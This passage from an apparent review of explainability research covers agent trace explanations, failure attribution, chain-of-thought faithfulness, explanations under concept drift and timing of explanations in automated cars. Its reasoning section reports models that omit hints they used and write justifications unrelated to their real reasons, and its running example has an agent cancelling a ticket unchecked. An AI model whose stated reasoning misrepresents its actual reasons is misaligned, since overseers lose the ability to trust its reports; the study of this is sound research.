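The method's treatment of internal evidence is a weakness, at least in a case like this one. Suppose the agent had looked nothing up but had written "This ticket is fully refundable" in its notes before cancelling. The label could then change from "Ungrounded" to "Self Grounded", which the method counts as agreement between behaviour and evidence, even though the agent would still have been guessing. When a requirement concerns a fact outside the agent, such as an airline's rules, a reader should probably treat "Self Grounded" as a warning too.

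Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions, most of them with tools such as web search and a calculator. For 32 of these traces, a person filled in the same report by hand. The method's reports reproduced 82% of the human entries on average, with any discrepancy counted as an error. When the same language model filled in the whole report in one go, it reproduced 6%. The method's score was lower, at 64%, on traces from an outside collection that did not show tool calls explicitly.

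People also rated the final texts. They rejected none of the method's 32 explanations as unfaithful to the trace, but they rejected 46% of those the language model wrote directly from the raw trace. They still rated 73% of these direct explanations as reasonably complete, so an explanation can seem thorough while misreporting what the agent did. For 99 of the 548 traces, the direct approach produced no explanation after 20 attempts, partly because some traces were too long for the free version of the model.

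A second language model then rated explanations for the full set of traces. It rated the method's version higher in overall quality in 206 of 416 cases and the direct version higher in one, and scored the rest equally. But its ratings were much more lenient than people's. On the traces that both had rated, people rated 33 explanations poor overall, and the model rated only 11 of those poor. It was better at spotting unfaithful explanations when it could compare them with the method's report, and caught 14 of the 16 that people had rejected.

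These are good results for a simple idea, though the human ratings cover only 12 questions. All the agents were answering questions, so nobody has yet shown that the method works as well for an agent that cancels flights. The method can also explain only what the trace contains. If the booking system had returned the refund rule but the trace had left it out, the method would wrongly report that the agent had no evidence.

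### Finding the step that caused a failure

The missing refund check is easy to find in a run with three steps. Real runs can have dozens or hundreds of steps, several of them faulty, and a developer wants to know which one to repair. Researchers call this problem *failure attribution*. They usually measure how often a method identifies the right step (step accuracy) and the right agent in a group (agent accuracy). *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is the coarser measure, because a method can pick the wrong step and still identify the right agent.

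*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used test for locating the cause of a failure, which contains 184 failed runs. Language models that only read the record of a run found the step that caused the failure in at most about 26% of the shorter runs and 9% of the longer ones.

The newest results are better. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint, such as "That ticket was non-refundable, so why did you cancel?" A language model searches the earlier steps for possible causes and sorts them by whether they introduced the error, passed it on or merely made it visible. It can also propose a missing action as a cause, such as a check that the booking agent never made. The software links the possible causes in a graph, considers hypothetical repairs, and looks for a small set of repairs that would block the paths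 from the error to the complaint. It never reruns the agent, so a language model estimates whether a repair would have worked.

Averaged across five recent language models, SIRCA found the right step in 44% of the shorter Who&When runs and 27% of the longer ones. More capable models were not clearly better. Who&When contains no complaints, so the software had to generate them from information about the failure. Jiang and colleagues therefore also tested SIRCA on 50 telecommunications runs with real complaints. It found at least one true cause in 47% of these runs. Only about a fifth of the steps it named were true causes, slightly less than with simpler methods, so a developer would have to check many steps that did not cause the failure.

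More complete records can make an agent system's failures much easier to trace. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs and recorded what each agent received as well as what it produced. Given these records and the correct answer to the task, an automated investigator identified the agent responsible for the failure in 66% of runs and the step responsible in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the investigator rerun the system from suspicious steps raised its step accuracy only from 30% to 33%. Chen and colleagues think even a developer could not reliably find the cause of failure in at least 21% of the runs in Who&When, which recorded only outputs.

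In a group of agents, the explanation of a failure also depends on how one assigns responsibility. Suppose a research agent invents a fact and a checking agent lets it through. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the run could still have recovered until then. But a developer might reasonably want to repair the research agent first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which examined 95 failed runs, distinguishes the origin, which is the earliest harmful deviation, from the decisive step, which is the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. Sometimes no single agent is at fault. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), an analysis of more than 1,600 records found that breakdowns in coordination did as much harm as errors by individual models.

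Even experts who examine the same record often disagree about which steps caused an agent to fail. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three specialists marked the steps that they thought led to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by only one. One specialist might expect an agent to search the web first, for example, while another would accept an attempt to solve the task with code.

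In and colleagues conclude that earlier tests underrated language models at this because the tests accepted only one answer. They propose asking several models and ranking the steps by how many models flag each one. On the longer runs, the best single model scored 0.44 for ranking quality, against 0.13 for a random order, and combinations of three models scored higher. A ranked list suits a developer, who can check the top few steps, but it is less useful for deciding who should pay for the customer's ticket.

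Naagarajan and Streif found another problem with the single right answer. They replayed 596 failed customer-service runs, looking for an action after which the task could no longer succeed, and found one in only 66. In the others, the agent had usually just given up, so the label marked the step where it stopped. A rule that always picked the last step, whatever the run contained, therefore matched the label 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs. On Who&When, the best rule of this kind is right only about 16% of the time for the shorter runs and 12% for the longer ones, so SIRCA's results there seem to reflect some skill.

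The most convincing evidence for a cause comes from rerunning the agent from an earlier point and seeing whether the outcome changes. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restarts an agent many times from different points in each of 47 failed attempts to repair software. The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through, often well before anything looked wrong. In one run of 41 steps, which took 232 restarts to analyze, the decisive step was step 13, and the first visible sign of failure came at step 19. A developer can use this method on code on a test machine, but not on real actions that can't be repeated, such as cancelling a flight.

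Researchers can also insert the error themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection built by inserting errors into successful runs and keeping the 12,326 runs that then failed, so the cause of each failure is known. But inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and a method that does well on them might still miss a check that an agent omitted.

### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

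A trace often includes a chain of thought, the reasoning that the agent writes step by step before it acts. This text may not explain the action, because a model may write down one reason and act on another. In the driving models that Song and colleagues tested, for instance, the written reasoning seemed to have little influence on the path the car took.

In one common test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as "the answer is 4" in a trigonometry problem, and see whether the model adopts that answer. If the model would otherwise have answered differently, the hint must have influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Usually, the models wrote a justification for the answer as if they had worked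 it out.

Both models date from early 2025, so the rates for current models may be quite different. The test also shows only that the reasoning left out something important; the steps the model did write down may still have mattered. The same paper describes another kind of gap, in which a model makes a mistake in one written step and later corrects it without comment. Following the written steps exactly would not lead to the model's answer, so the model must have done part of the work outside them.

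Other tests interfere with the reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes between changing the written steps and removing the knowledge behind a step from the model itself. In both cases, researchers then check whether the answer changes. The results are related but not interchangeable, because a model that still has the underlying knowledge might reach the same answer even after its text is changed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning and checks whether the model continues from them. If the model still reaches the right answer, the written steps probably had little effect on the answer.

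*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that earlier studies found written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. A model may be unable to do a hard calculation without writing down intermediate results. On easier questions, it may settle on an answer early and keep writing long afterwards. An agent's reasoning about a complicated itinerary might therefore deserve more trust than its reasons for a simple choice. However, these studies mostly concern answers to questions, and agents also react to tools and memory.

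A correct answer also gives little assurance that a model's written reasoning is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured how far models' answers depended on anything other than the steps that should have supported them, and found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness. Uncertainty tended to be higher for less faithful answers, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and question sets. High uncertainty could therefore be an easy way to flag written reasons that need checking, at least where the correlation is strong.

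Suppose the booking agent had written, "The ticket is refundable, so I will cancel." A developer could delete that sentence in a test copy of the system and let the agent continue. If it still cancelled, the sentence may have made no difference, or the agent might have made the same assumption again without writing it down. A clearer test would have the fare tool return "non-refundable" before the agent decides. If the agent still cancelled, the refund was probably not its real reason.

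## What happens to an explanation when the system changes?

Rerunning the booking agent can test its stated reason only if the agent has not changed since giving it. Users have a similar problem when they remember an explanation and apply it after the system has changed.

A true explanation of a past decision stays true when the system changes, but what the user infers from it about the future may no longer hold. Counterfactual explanations encourage such inferences. For example, "The bank would have approved you with 2,000 euros less debt" sounds like advice, but it only describes the model on the day of the decision.

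How an explanation expires depends on what has changed:

| What changes | Example on the ferry | Explanations already given | What users have learned to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | Kayaks fill the harbour in summer, and the software stays the same | They still describe how the software decides, but it may now decide badly | Users may rely on the ferry in situations it no longer handles well |
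| The system, by learning in use | The ferry adjusts its steering after every crossing | They become outdated little by little, on no particular date | Expectations drift away from the ferry's behaviour without any warning |
| The system, through an update | The developer installs a new version overnight | Many may become outdated at once, but the developer can compare the two versions | Expectations may be wrong the next morning, though an announcement can help |

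These changes often occur together, because concept drift (a change in the data over time) is a common reason for a system to learn or for a developer to retrain it. If a model does not adapt to the drift, its old explanations stay accurate but its decisions may get worse, while adapting well may quickly make those explanations outdated.

### How advice expires

Suppose a lender scores each applicant's income *x* and savings *y* from 0 to 1 and approves anyone with *x* above 0.5. It rejects an applicant at (0.4, 0.2) and explains that (0.55, 0.2) would pass. The model then keeps learning and starts to take savings into account, so the boundary between approval and rejection turns anticlockwise about the point (0.5, 0.5). Once it has turned through an angle *t*, the model approves an applicant if

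(*x* − 0.5) cos *t* + (*y* − 0.5) sin *t* > 0

For the advised point, the left side is 0.05 cos *t* − 0.3 sin *t*. This is positive only while tan *t* is below 1/6, so the advice fails once the boundary has turned more than about 9.5 degrees.

| Turn of the boundary | Income needed with savings of 0.2 | Does an income of 0.55 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | above 0.500 | Yes |
| 5° | above 0.526 | Yes |
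| 10° | above 0.553 | No |
| 20° | above 0.609 | No |

An applicant who spent a year raising their income to 0.55 could therefore follow the lender's advice exactly and still be rejected. Advice to aim for 0.65 would last longer, until the boundary had turned almost 27 degrees, but it requires an increase of 0.25 instead of 0.15 and would eventually fail too. The best advice also changes. At first the applicant only needs to raise their income, but after the boundary turns 20 degrees, the smallest change that would win approval is to just past (0.585, 0.267), which means saving more as well.

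### Repairing old advice

Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, tried to keep such advice up to date while a model changes repeatedly. Earlier work had mostly tried to make each explanation robust enough to survive one limited change. They measure validity as the share of explanations that still work:

Val_t = (1/|*A_t*|) Σ 𝟙[*f_t*(*x′_i*) = *c′_i*]

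Here *A_t* is the set of explanations still in use at time *t*, *f_t* is the current model, *x′_i* is the advised point, and *c′_i* is the result it should produce. 𝟙 is 1 if the model gives that result and 0 otherwise. The software retires an explanation when the model would now approve the original application.

It repairs an explanation when the advised point no longer works, or when the model's confidence in the desired result falls below 60%. Each repair moves the point a short distance:

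*x′* ← *x′* + α*d*, where *d* points along λ_u *û* + λ_r *r̂*

û points towards a correction, and r̂ points back to the original application so that the advised change is no larger than necessary. The correction has twice the weight of the pull back (λ_u = 2, λ_r = 1), and each step has a length of 0.05. In one version, the correction points towards recent cases that actually had the desired result. In the other, the software tries small random changes around the advised point and moves in the direction that most raises the model's confidence. It also occasionally moves towards recent cases.

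With the boundary turned 10 degrees, and if the software estimates the direction correctly, one step of the second kind would move the lender's advice from (0.55, 0.2) to about (0.597, 0.217). The new advice would work until the boundary had turned about 19 degrees.

Kostrzewa and colleagues tested the method on three artificial data streams. In one of them, Rotating Hyperplane, the boundary turns much as the lender's does. They trained two types of model, a logistic regression and a decision tree that adapts to new data, on 1,000 samples each. The models then learned from 2,000 more, and the software checked the explanations after every ten. The original explanations came from RobX, a method designed to survive changes to a model. At the end of each stream, this share of the explanations was still valid:

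| Stream | Model | Left unrepaired | Repaired towards recent cases | Repaired mainly by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating Hyperplane | Logistic regression | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotating Hyperplane | Adaptive tree | 35% | 100% | 97% |
| Sine | Logistic regression | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Sine | Adaptive tree | 71% | 99% | 95% |
| SEA | Logistic regression | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SEA | Adaptive tree | 99% | 100% | 100% |

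The benefit of repair depends on the kind of drift, since nearly all the unrepaired explanations stayed valid on SEA. Repaired advice also required larger changes. On Rotating Hyperplane with logistic regression, it was 0.57 from the original case on average, compared with 0.29 for new advice from a simple search for the nearest accepted case. The simple search always gave valid advice and took a fraction of the time, but its advice was less plausible. Only about half of the recent cases around its advised points belonged to the desired class, compared with at least 92% for repaired advice. Generating new RobX explanations worked as well as repair in this setting, but in the timed tests with the adaptive tree, generating them once took about three times as long as 200 rounds of repairs.

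These were small synthetic problems with gradual drift. Real applicants have more than a few characteristics, and a sudden change could leave the advised point many steps from any valid one. Repair also doesn't help an applicant who has already acted on the old advice. The applicant who reached 0.55 needs a decision, and the repaired advice would still start from their situation a year ago. An applicant who has not acted yet benefits only if the lender sends them the repaired advice.

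### Describing the drift itself

Repaired advice does not tell the lender's staff what has changed, which they may want to know before they retrain the model. Hinder and Hammer (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift*, propose showing people typical examples from before and after the change. To choose them, the software estimates how likely each data point *x* is to come from each period and turns these probabilities, *p_x*, into a score:

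*i*(*x*) = 1 − *H*(*p_x*) / log |*T*|

*H* is entropy, which is high when the probabilities are evenly spread, and |*T*| is the number of periods. With two periods, a point equally likely to come from either scores 0, and a point that could come from only one scores 1. A point with a 90% chance of coming from the later period scores about 0.53. The software multiplies this score by how common such points are, so that a rare case does not count as typical. It then pairs each example with a similar one from the other period.

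*Model based Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) generalises this approach. It trains a model to predict whether a data point comes from before or after the change, then explains that model with any standard method. In the paper's example, a webcam films a zoo enclosure where grey foxes replace red ones. The model uses the fox to tell earlier pictures from later ones, and a counterfactual explanation shows a red fox next to a grey one. A heat map would be less useful here because it could highlight the fox without showing whether its fur had changed colour or there were no longer any foxes.

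The method needs a date to separate "before" from "after". For gradual drift, Hinder and colleagues instead divide the data into regions that change in the same way over time. They also changed one to five features partway through a data stream to test whether the method could identify them. It did worse as more features changed. When they set features to zero and used a small neural network to tell the periods apart, the method's score fell from 0.95 for one feature to 0.77 for five.

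Both methods explain a change in the data, which may not match a change in the system. The lender might learn that recent applicants have smaller savings, but not that the model now gives savings more weight. Adding the model's decisions to the data might reveal this, but someone would still have to separate the effect of new applicants from the effect of a new decision boundary.

### Same answers, different reasons

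The reasons for a model's answers can also change while the answers stay the same. Researchers call this explanation drift and have studied it mostly in continual learning, where a model must learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. For example, a model might keep naming a bird species correctly but come to rely on the leaves behind the bird instead of its beak. Accuracy tests would miss this unless they included photos of the bird against other backgrounds.

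*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) gives a simple measure, which compares how a model ranks its inputs by importance at two successive points in training:

*d_t*(*x*) = 1 − ρ(*E_t*(*x*), *E*_{t−1}(*x*))

*E_t*(*x*) is the list of importance scores for input *x* at time *t*, ρ is the rank correlation between the lists at two times, and drift is 1 − ρ. If a model uses four inputs and the top two swap places, ρ is 0.8 and the drift is 0.2. If the whole order reverses, the drift is 2. The average drift over a fixed set of examples could also serve as a warning to developers whose system learns in use. But low drift only means that the ranking is stable, so a model that has always relied on the leaves would have a drift of 0.

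Some methods for preventing explanation drift share this blind spot. They store a heat map with each saved training image and penalise the model if its later heat maps differ. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) points out that if the model was already relying on the leaves when it stored the map, the penalty will keep it relying on them. The paper's method takes its targets from outside the model. A language model lists visible features of each class, such as a curved beak, and image software finds them in the saved images. Training then rewards the model for relying on those regions.

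They tested this on 200 bird species, which the model learned in ten groups. The new method's final accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 72.2% for RRR, an established method that stores heat maps. Giving RRR the same explanation technique as the new method raised its accuracy only to 73.3%, so the technique alone does not account for the difference. Accuracy on earlier groups fell by an average of 5.3 percentage points with the new method and 9.1 with RRR. The new method's heat maps also overlapped more with regions that people had marked in the pictures (59%, compared with 53% for RRR).

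The accuracy results are stronger evidence than the better overlap between the heat maps and the bird's features, which is partly to be expected because training directly rewarded it. The method also changes the model so that its reasons look sensible to people, which works only where somebody already knows the right reasons. It is easy to list a bird's features, but there may be no such list for a ferry's steering policy in a crowded harbour.

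Preventing change inside a model can also hinder learning. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) tracked the internal activity of neural networks as they learned one task after another. Replaying old examples preserved the networks' performance on earlier tasks, but their internal representations of the same inputs kept drifting. An explanation that depends on what particular parts of a network represent could therefore become inaccurate even while the network still performs the task well. When the researchers held an old representation in place, the networks became worse at learning new tasks. Elisha and colleagues avoided this problem, perhaps because their method constrains which parts of a picture matter but leaves the network fairly free in how it represents them.

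### A lasting record of explanations

In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) propose a permanent record that grows throughout a model's life and that developers, operators and auditors can query. They borrow an idea from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that a scientific theory has to fit everything observed but need not be true about what nobody can observe. Their record likewise has to agree with every recorded decision of the model, but they don't claim that it describes the model's hidden reasoning.

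The record has five parts: the observations, the chosen type of readable model, procedures for building and revising a model of that type, the current readable model, and documentation that lets an outsider check and maintain the record. In the trial version, the readable model is a set of "boxes", each giving a range for up to three features and a predicted class. When a new observation does not fit, the software stretches a box, adds one, or breaks up a box that predicted the wrong class.

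Müller and colleagues tried this on a neural network that predicts the age group of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from seven measurements. The software revised its rules in response to 187 of the 4,177 observations and ended with only 20 boxes. Answers to different questions come from the same rules, so an auditor and an operator should not receive contradictory accounts. But rules that match every past case may not match the next one. The software also uses LIME to choose the features for each box, so any poorly chosen features would carry over into the record.

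The larger problem for an adaptive system is that Müller and colleagues assume a fixed model. They suggest starting a new record when somebody replaces the model, perhaps by running the old inputs through the new version. A lender that updates its model twice a year could then compare the two records to see which decisions had changed. But the approach would not suit a ferry that learns after every crossing, because each record would cover only one crossing. Müller and colleagues leave continually changing models to future work.

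Kostrzewa and colleagues maintain a more modest record, a list of explanations that they update as the model changes. For each case, the list holds the original input, the current advice, the desired result and whether anyone still needs the advice. Each repair overwrites the previous advice, so if the applicant complained, the lender could not look up what it had told them. A usable record would probably have to keep every version with its date and the model it described. That is less elegant than a single theory, but it would let the lender answer the complaint.

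### What updates do to users

An update can also make users' knowledge of a system's errors out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who has learned over a year to trust a 95% accurate system about elderly patients. Its developer then replaces it with a system that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions, despite the higher accuracy, because they still trust the system about these patients.

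To test this, they had online workers sort objects as defective or sound with an AI called Marvin. The workers could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves, with no reward and no risk. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

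Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better when the update only removed errors, so that Marvin now failed only on small blue squares. When it introduced new kinds of errors, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%. They partly recovered as they learned the new pattern, so some of the damage may be temporary, but in a hospital even a short period of relearning could harm patients.

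Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 85, including 68 of the original 80. The score is 68/80, or 0.85, and users will see errors on 12 cases that the old model got right. When the researchers retrained real prediction models on more data, the scores were often much lower. One model for predicting deaths in hospital improved overall but kept only 40% of the old model's correct answers. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of performance.

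*Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) examined what happens when an update changes only the explanations. Participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous with advice from a model that highlighted the two features that mattered most. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced an update. For the next 15, all participants saw the same predictions, but some saw nearly the same explanations the old model would have given, and others saw almost entirely different ones. A second experiment used loans, which participants knew more about.

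Participants in both experiments noticed the changes, but Wang and Yin found no reliable effect on how often participants followed the advice. For loans, participants' stated trust and satisfaction depended on whether the new explanations fitted what they already believed. This is a little worrying because the recommendations had not changed. A developer could raise trust by releasing explanations that sound more familiar, and an accurate explanation of an unexpected pattern could lower it.

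### Policies that learn in use

There is much less evidence for reinforcement-learning policies. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) reports the closest experiment, in which 280 people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and avoided lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the agent received a new policy, which could be better or worse than the old one. Most participants then watched the two policies side by side and chose which to keep. Some saw them on the grid they had just corrected, some on a random grid, and some on the grid where the policies' scores differed most. A fourth group only received a notice that the agent had changed.

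When the new policy was worse overall, participants who saw the grid with the largest difference chose correctly 73% of the time. Those who saw the familiar grid chose correctly only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. Yet both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, and those who saw the familiar grid felt they better understood how their corrections had changed the agent. Before accepting an update to the ferry, an operator could similarly watch both versions in a simulated situation where they behave very differently.

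The agent in this experiment did not really learn from its users, because the software picked each new policy from a small set the researchers had trained beforehand. The software could also find the most revealing grid only because the researchers had already defined what counted as a good score. Changes in a policy that is still learning may be harder to show. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that when a common algorithm learned Atari games, a single learning step typically changed its preferred action in about 10% of all situations. Much of this change may not be needed to improve the policy. A policy in use might learn more slowly than these policies did in training, but the result suggests that a list of every changed action would be useless to a person.

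Some tools help developers follow a policy as it learns. *REVEAL-IT* (2024) draws the parts of a policy's network that changed most during training and shows which of those parts are shared by several sub-tasks. XRL-DINE also works during learning, but only one step at a time. Neither tool corrects explanations people have already received.

Kostrzewa and colleagues tested a repair method on classifiers, and Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment with people who rely on a system as it changes. Neither seems to have an equivalent for such policies, and equivalents would be harder to build. A changed loan decision is easy to detect, but a ferry that now slows down five seconds earlier may surprise nobody, or may confuse a skipper who had learned to cross just ahead of it.

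## When should a system explain itself, and how much should it say?

Nobody could follow an explanation of everything an autonomous system does. A controller that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it explained only one in a thousand, its user would still get a message every 100 seconds. Most of these decisions are small corrections within a larger manoeuvre, so it makes more sense to explain events, such as a stop or a lane change, though even one message per event can be too much.

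Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, compared two versions of a voice assistant in a virtual-reality simulation of a fully automated car. One played a message at the start of every event. The selective version used the same recordings but played them at once, 20 seconds later or not at all. The researchers had fixed these choices in advance, based on what the passenger could see and whether the message would still be useful later. Each of the 41 participants rode with both versions and rated them from 1 to 7 after every event:

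| Event | What the passenger was doing | Selective version | Interruption (every event / selective) | Usefulness (every event / selective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | At once | 1.9 / 2.5 | 5.9 / 5.9 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Delayed | 4.3 / 2.5 | 5.1 / 4.8 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Delayed | 4.0 / 2.6 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
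| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | No message | 3.7 / 1.5 | 4.7 / 2.4 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | No message | 3.9 / 1.6 | 3.9 / 2.5 |
| Mild slowdown | Watching a video | No message | 4.4 / 2.2 | 3.6 / 2.4 |

Participants found a delayed message less of an interruption than an immediate one and about as useful. Leaving the message out also reduced interruption, but it made the assistant seem less useful. Passengers watching the road could see the pedestrian for themselves, yet they did not find silence any more appropriate than a message. One participant said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event."

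Average trust was nearly the same for both versions, at 4.95 and 4.96. Hamid and colleagues did not ask participants about anxiety, which silence might increase. Participants' pupils widened more during the pedestrian and roadworks events when no message came. The researchers take this as a sign that passengers still responded to the events, but pupils can also widen with tension.

Small differences in these ratings deserve some caution. Both versions played the same message at the same moment for the emergency vehicle, but participants rated it half a point more interruptive in the selective version, perhaps because it broke a longer silence. All the participants were between 19 and 30, and most had never ridden in an automated car. People who commute in one every day might want far fewer messages.

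### Four triggers

The researchers could choose the best response to six scripted events, but a car on a real road needs a general rule for when to explain. There are four main candidates:

| Trigger | When the explanation comes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous display | All the time, usually on a screen | People who are looking elsewhere, or who overlook the one item that matters |
| Request | When somebody asks | People who have not noticed a problem or have no time to ask |
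| Detected anomaly | When software measures a high risk or a fault | Ordinary behaviour that puzzles people, and faults the software fails to detect |
| Predicted surprise | When software expects the behaviour to surprise somebody | Surprises it did not foresee, and faulty behaviour that people have come to expect |

The case for predicting surprise comes partly from a survey by Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*. They asked 33 people about a kitchen robot that does unexpected things, such as going to the dishwasher when asked to clear cups from the table. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, so if half of the people at one point on the scale wanted an explanation, about 77% would want one at the next.

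Wang and colleagues then designed a simple trigger for explanations. For every action, the software keeps a list of the actions a particular user expects to follow it. If the robot's next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list. A robot that starts with empty lists therefore explains each transition between actions once, and its explanations gradually stop.

This method takes little computation and is easy to check, but its lists of actions leave out the situations that made those actions sensible. Suppose an autonomous ferry used it. After explaining why it slowed and turned for a sailing boat, the ferry would not explain that sequence again, even if it did the same thing in empty water. The lists would also need resetting after an update that changed the ferry's reasons for turning.

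In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tried to use sensor data to predict when passengers need an explanation. They drove 29 people around a 14.8-kilometre route in South Korea in a car that seemed to drive itself, with the human driver hidden behind a partition. Passengers said "now" whenever they wanted to know more. On average, they asked 4.5 times in a ride of about half an hour. That is about nine times an hour, a quarter of the rate of 36 messages an hour mentioned above. Two people never asked, and one asked 19 times.

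The researchers trained a neural network to detect when passengers wanted an explanation, using the car's movements and controls and the passenger's pulse and skin response. It found 74% of these moments, and 76% of the moments it flagged were correct. Without the passenger's body signals, it still found 70%. These results are promising for a small dataset, but the researchers counted a flag as correct even if it came up to five seconds after the request, when a prediction is no longer much use. They also split their data by request rather than by passenger, so the figures may be too high for new passengers.

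Passengers asked for explanations most often while relaxing or looking out of the window, and less often while reading or using their phones. Busy passengers may not want explanations, or they may not notice that there is anything to ask about, and a car that explains itself only on request cannot distinguish between these cases.

The passengers in South Korea met no emergencies but still asked about ordinary stops, turns and lane changes. A car that explained only near-crashes would have explained none of these, yet earlier research favoured explaining only dangerous moments. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of how necessary an explanation was in 1,103 driving videos. People tended to agree that near-crashes and emergencies needed explaining, and agreed less about ordinary driving, according to the summary in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous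 Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024).

A continuous display may work better than continuous speech because people can look away from it. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested displays in cars on the road, some always on and some appearing only in risky traffic. Showing passengers what the car had detected improved their trust and awareness of the situation without adding to their mental workload, even when the display gave no reasons. Showing the display only at risky moments helped mainly when passengers felt overwhelmed.

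Drivers who share control have less attention to spare. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) cites a study by Koo and others in which constant explanations could overload and distract the driver of a partly automated car. It suggests alerts for only a few events, such as a sensor failure, a marked change in driving conditions or a request to take over.

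These triggers can be combined. A car could show on a screen what it has detected, speak only about serious events, and let the passenger ask about anything else. This would cover some of the gaps in the table, but no trigger helps if the car has missed a hazard and the passenger is not looking at the road.

### What the car is doing, or why

In South Korea, passengers asked only what the car was doing in about half of their requests, and also asked why in the other half. They never asked only why. They usually just wanted to know about the manoeuvre when the car turned or changed lanes, but more often wanted the reason too when it slowed or stopped. That reason was most commonly a traffic light or the traffic ahead.

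The kitchen survey seems to contradict this. Participants rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. Describing only the action scored 1.5, naming the robot's overall goal scored 1.6, and giving the key circumstances behind the action scored 4.4. The results probably differ because participants already knew from the survey what the robot had done, so describing the action added little. A passenger who feels the car brake, however, may not know whether it is about to stop, so "stopping" is useful information.

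Longer explanations did not score higher. Adding an unnecessary further action to an explanation of the key circumstances lowered its score from 4.4 to 4.1, and a long list of the robot's current beliefs scored 3.9. Participants read these explanations in an online questionnaire, presumably at their own pace. Extra words are probably a greater burden for somebody listening in traffic.

When a system gives a reason for its action, the reason can also be wrong. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) tested messages such as "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" when the cyclist was actually a pedestrian. "Braking" by itself would have been correct, but it would have hidden the car's mistake. The shorter message may be better for a passenger who wants reassurance, but a person supervising the car would need to know that it had misidentified the pedestrian.

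Most of the evidence on timing is older. Kim and colleagues cite two studies, one of them *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), in which explanations before a manoeuvre built more trust than explanations afterwards. But a car can explain a manoeuvre beforehand only if it has planned it in advance, and it has no time to do so when it brakes for a child who runs into the road. An early message can also turn out to be false, for example if the car announces a lane change and then has to abandon it.

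Where there is time, explaining both before and after the system acts may work best. *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study of AI systems by Chen and others, in which early explanations helped people anticipate bias and later ones helped them understand what had happened. People who received both judged more accurately how far to trust the system. A car, for example, could announce "stopping ahead" before the manoeuvre and give the reason once it has stopped.

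### When a person has to take over

Some automated cars let the driver look away from the road but may ask them to take over at short notice. Bairy and colleagues measured how quickly people can act on even the simplest message. In a computer game, 17 participants moved between three lanes to collect coins of a colour named on the screen. They took 2.58 seconds on average to act on this one-word instruction, close to the three seconds an earlier model of attention had predicted.

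A car at 120 kilometres an hour travels 86 metres in 2.58 seconds. The players may have spent some of their time waiting for a suitable coin, but they were already looking at the screen with their fingers on the keys. A driver watching a film would have to look up, find the controls and work out what was happening on the road. Designers would also need to allow for people who are slower than average.

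In those few seconds, the driver needs to know whether the car is still steering, what it has detected and what it will do next. "Take over. Lane closed ahead. Car is braking" covers most of this in eight words. The message "The car is requesting a takeover because confidence in its lane detection has fallen below the permitted level" gives a more precise reason but doesn't help the driver decide what to do next. A reason like "Left camera blocked" does help, because it explains the request and prompts the driver to check the left side. A display should therefore include a reason only if the reason would change what the driver does in the next few seconds.

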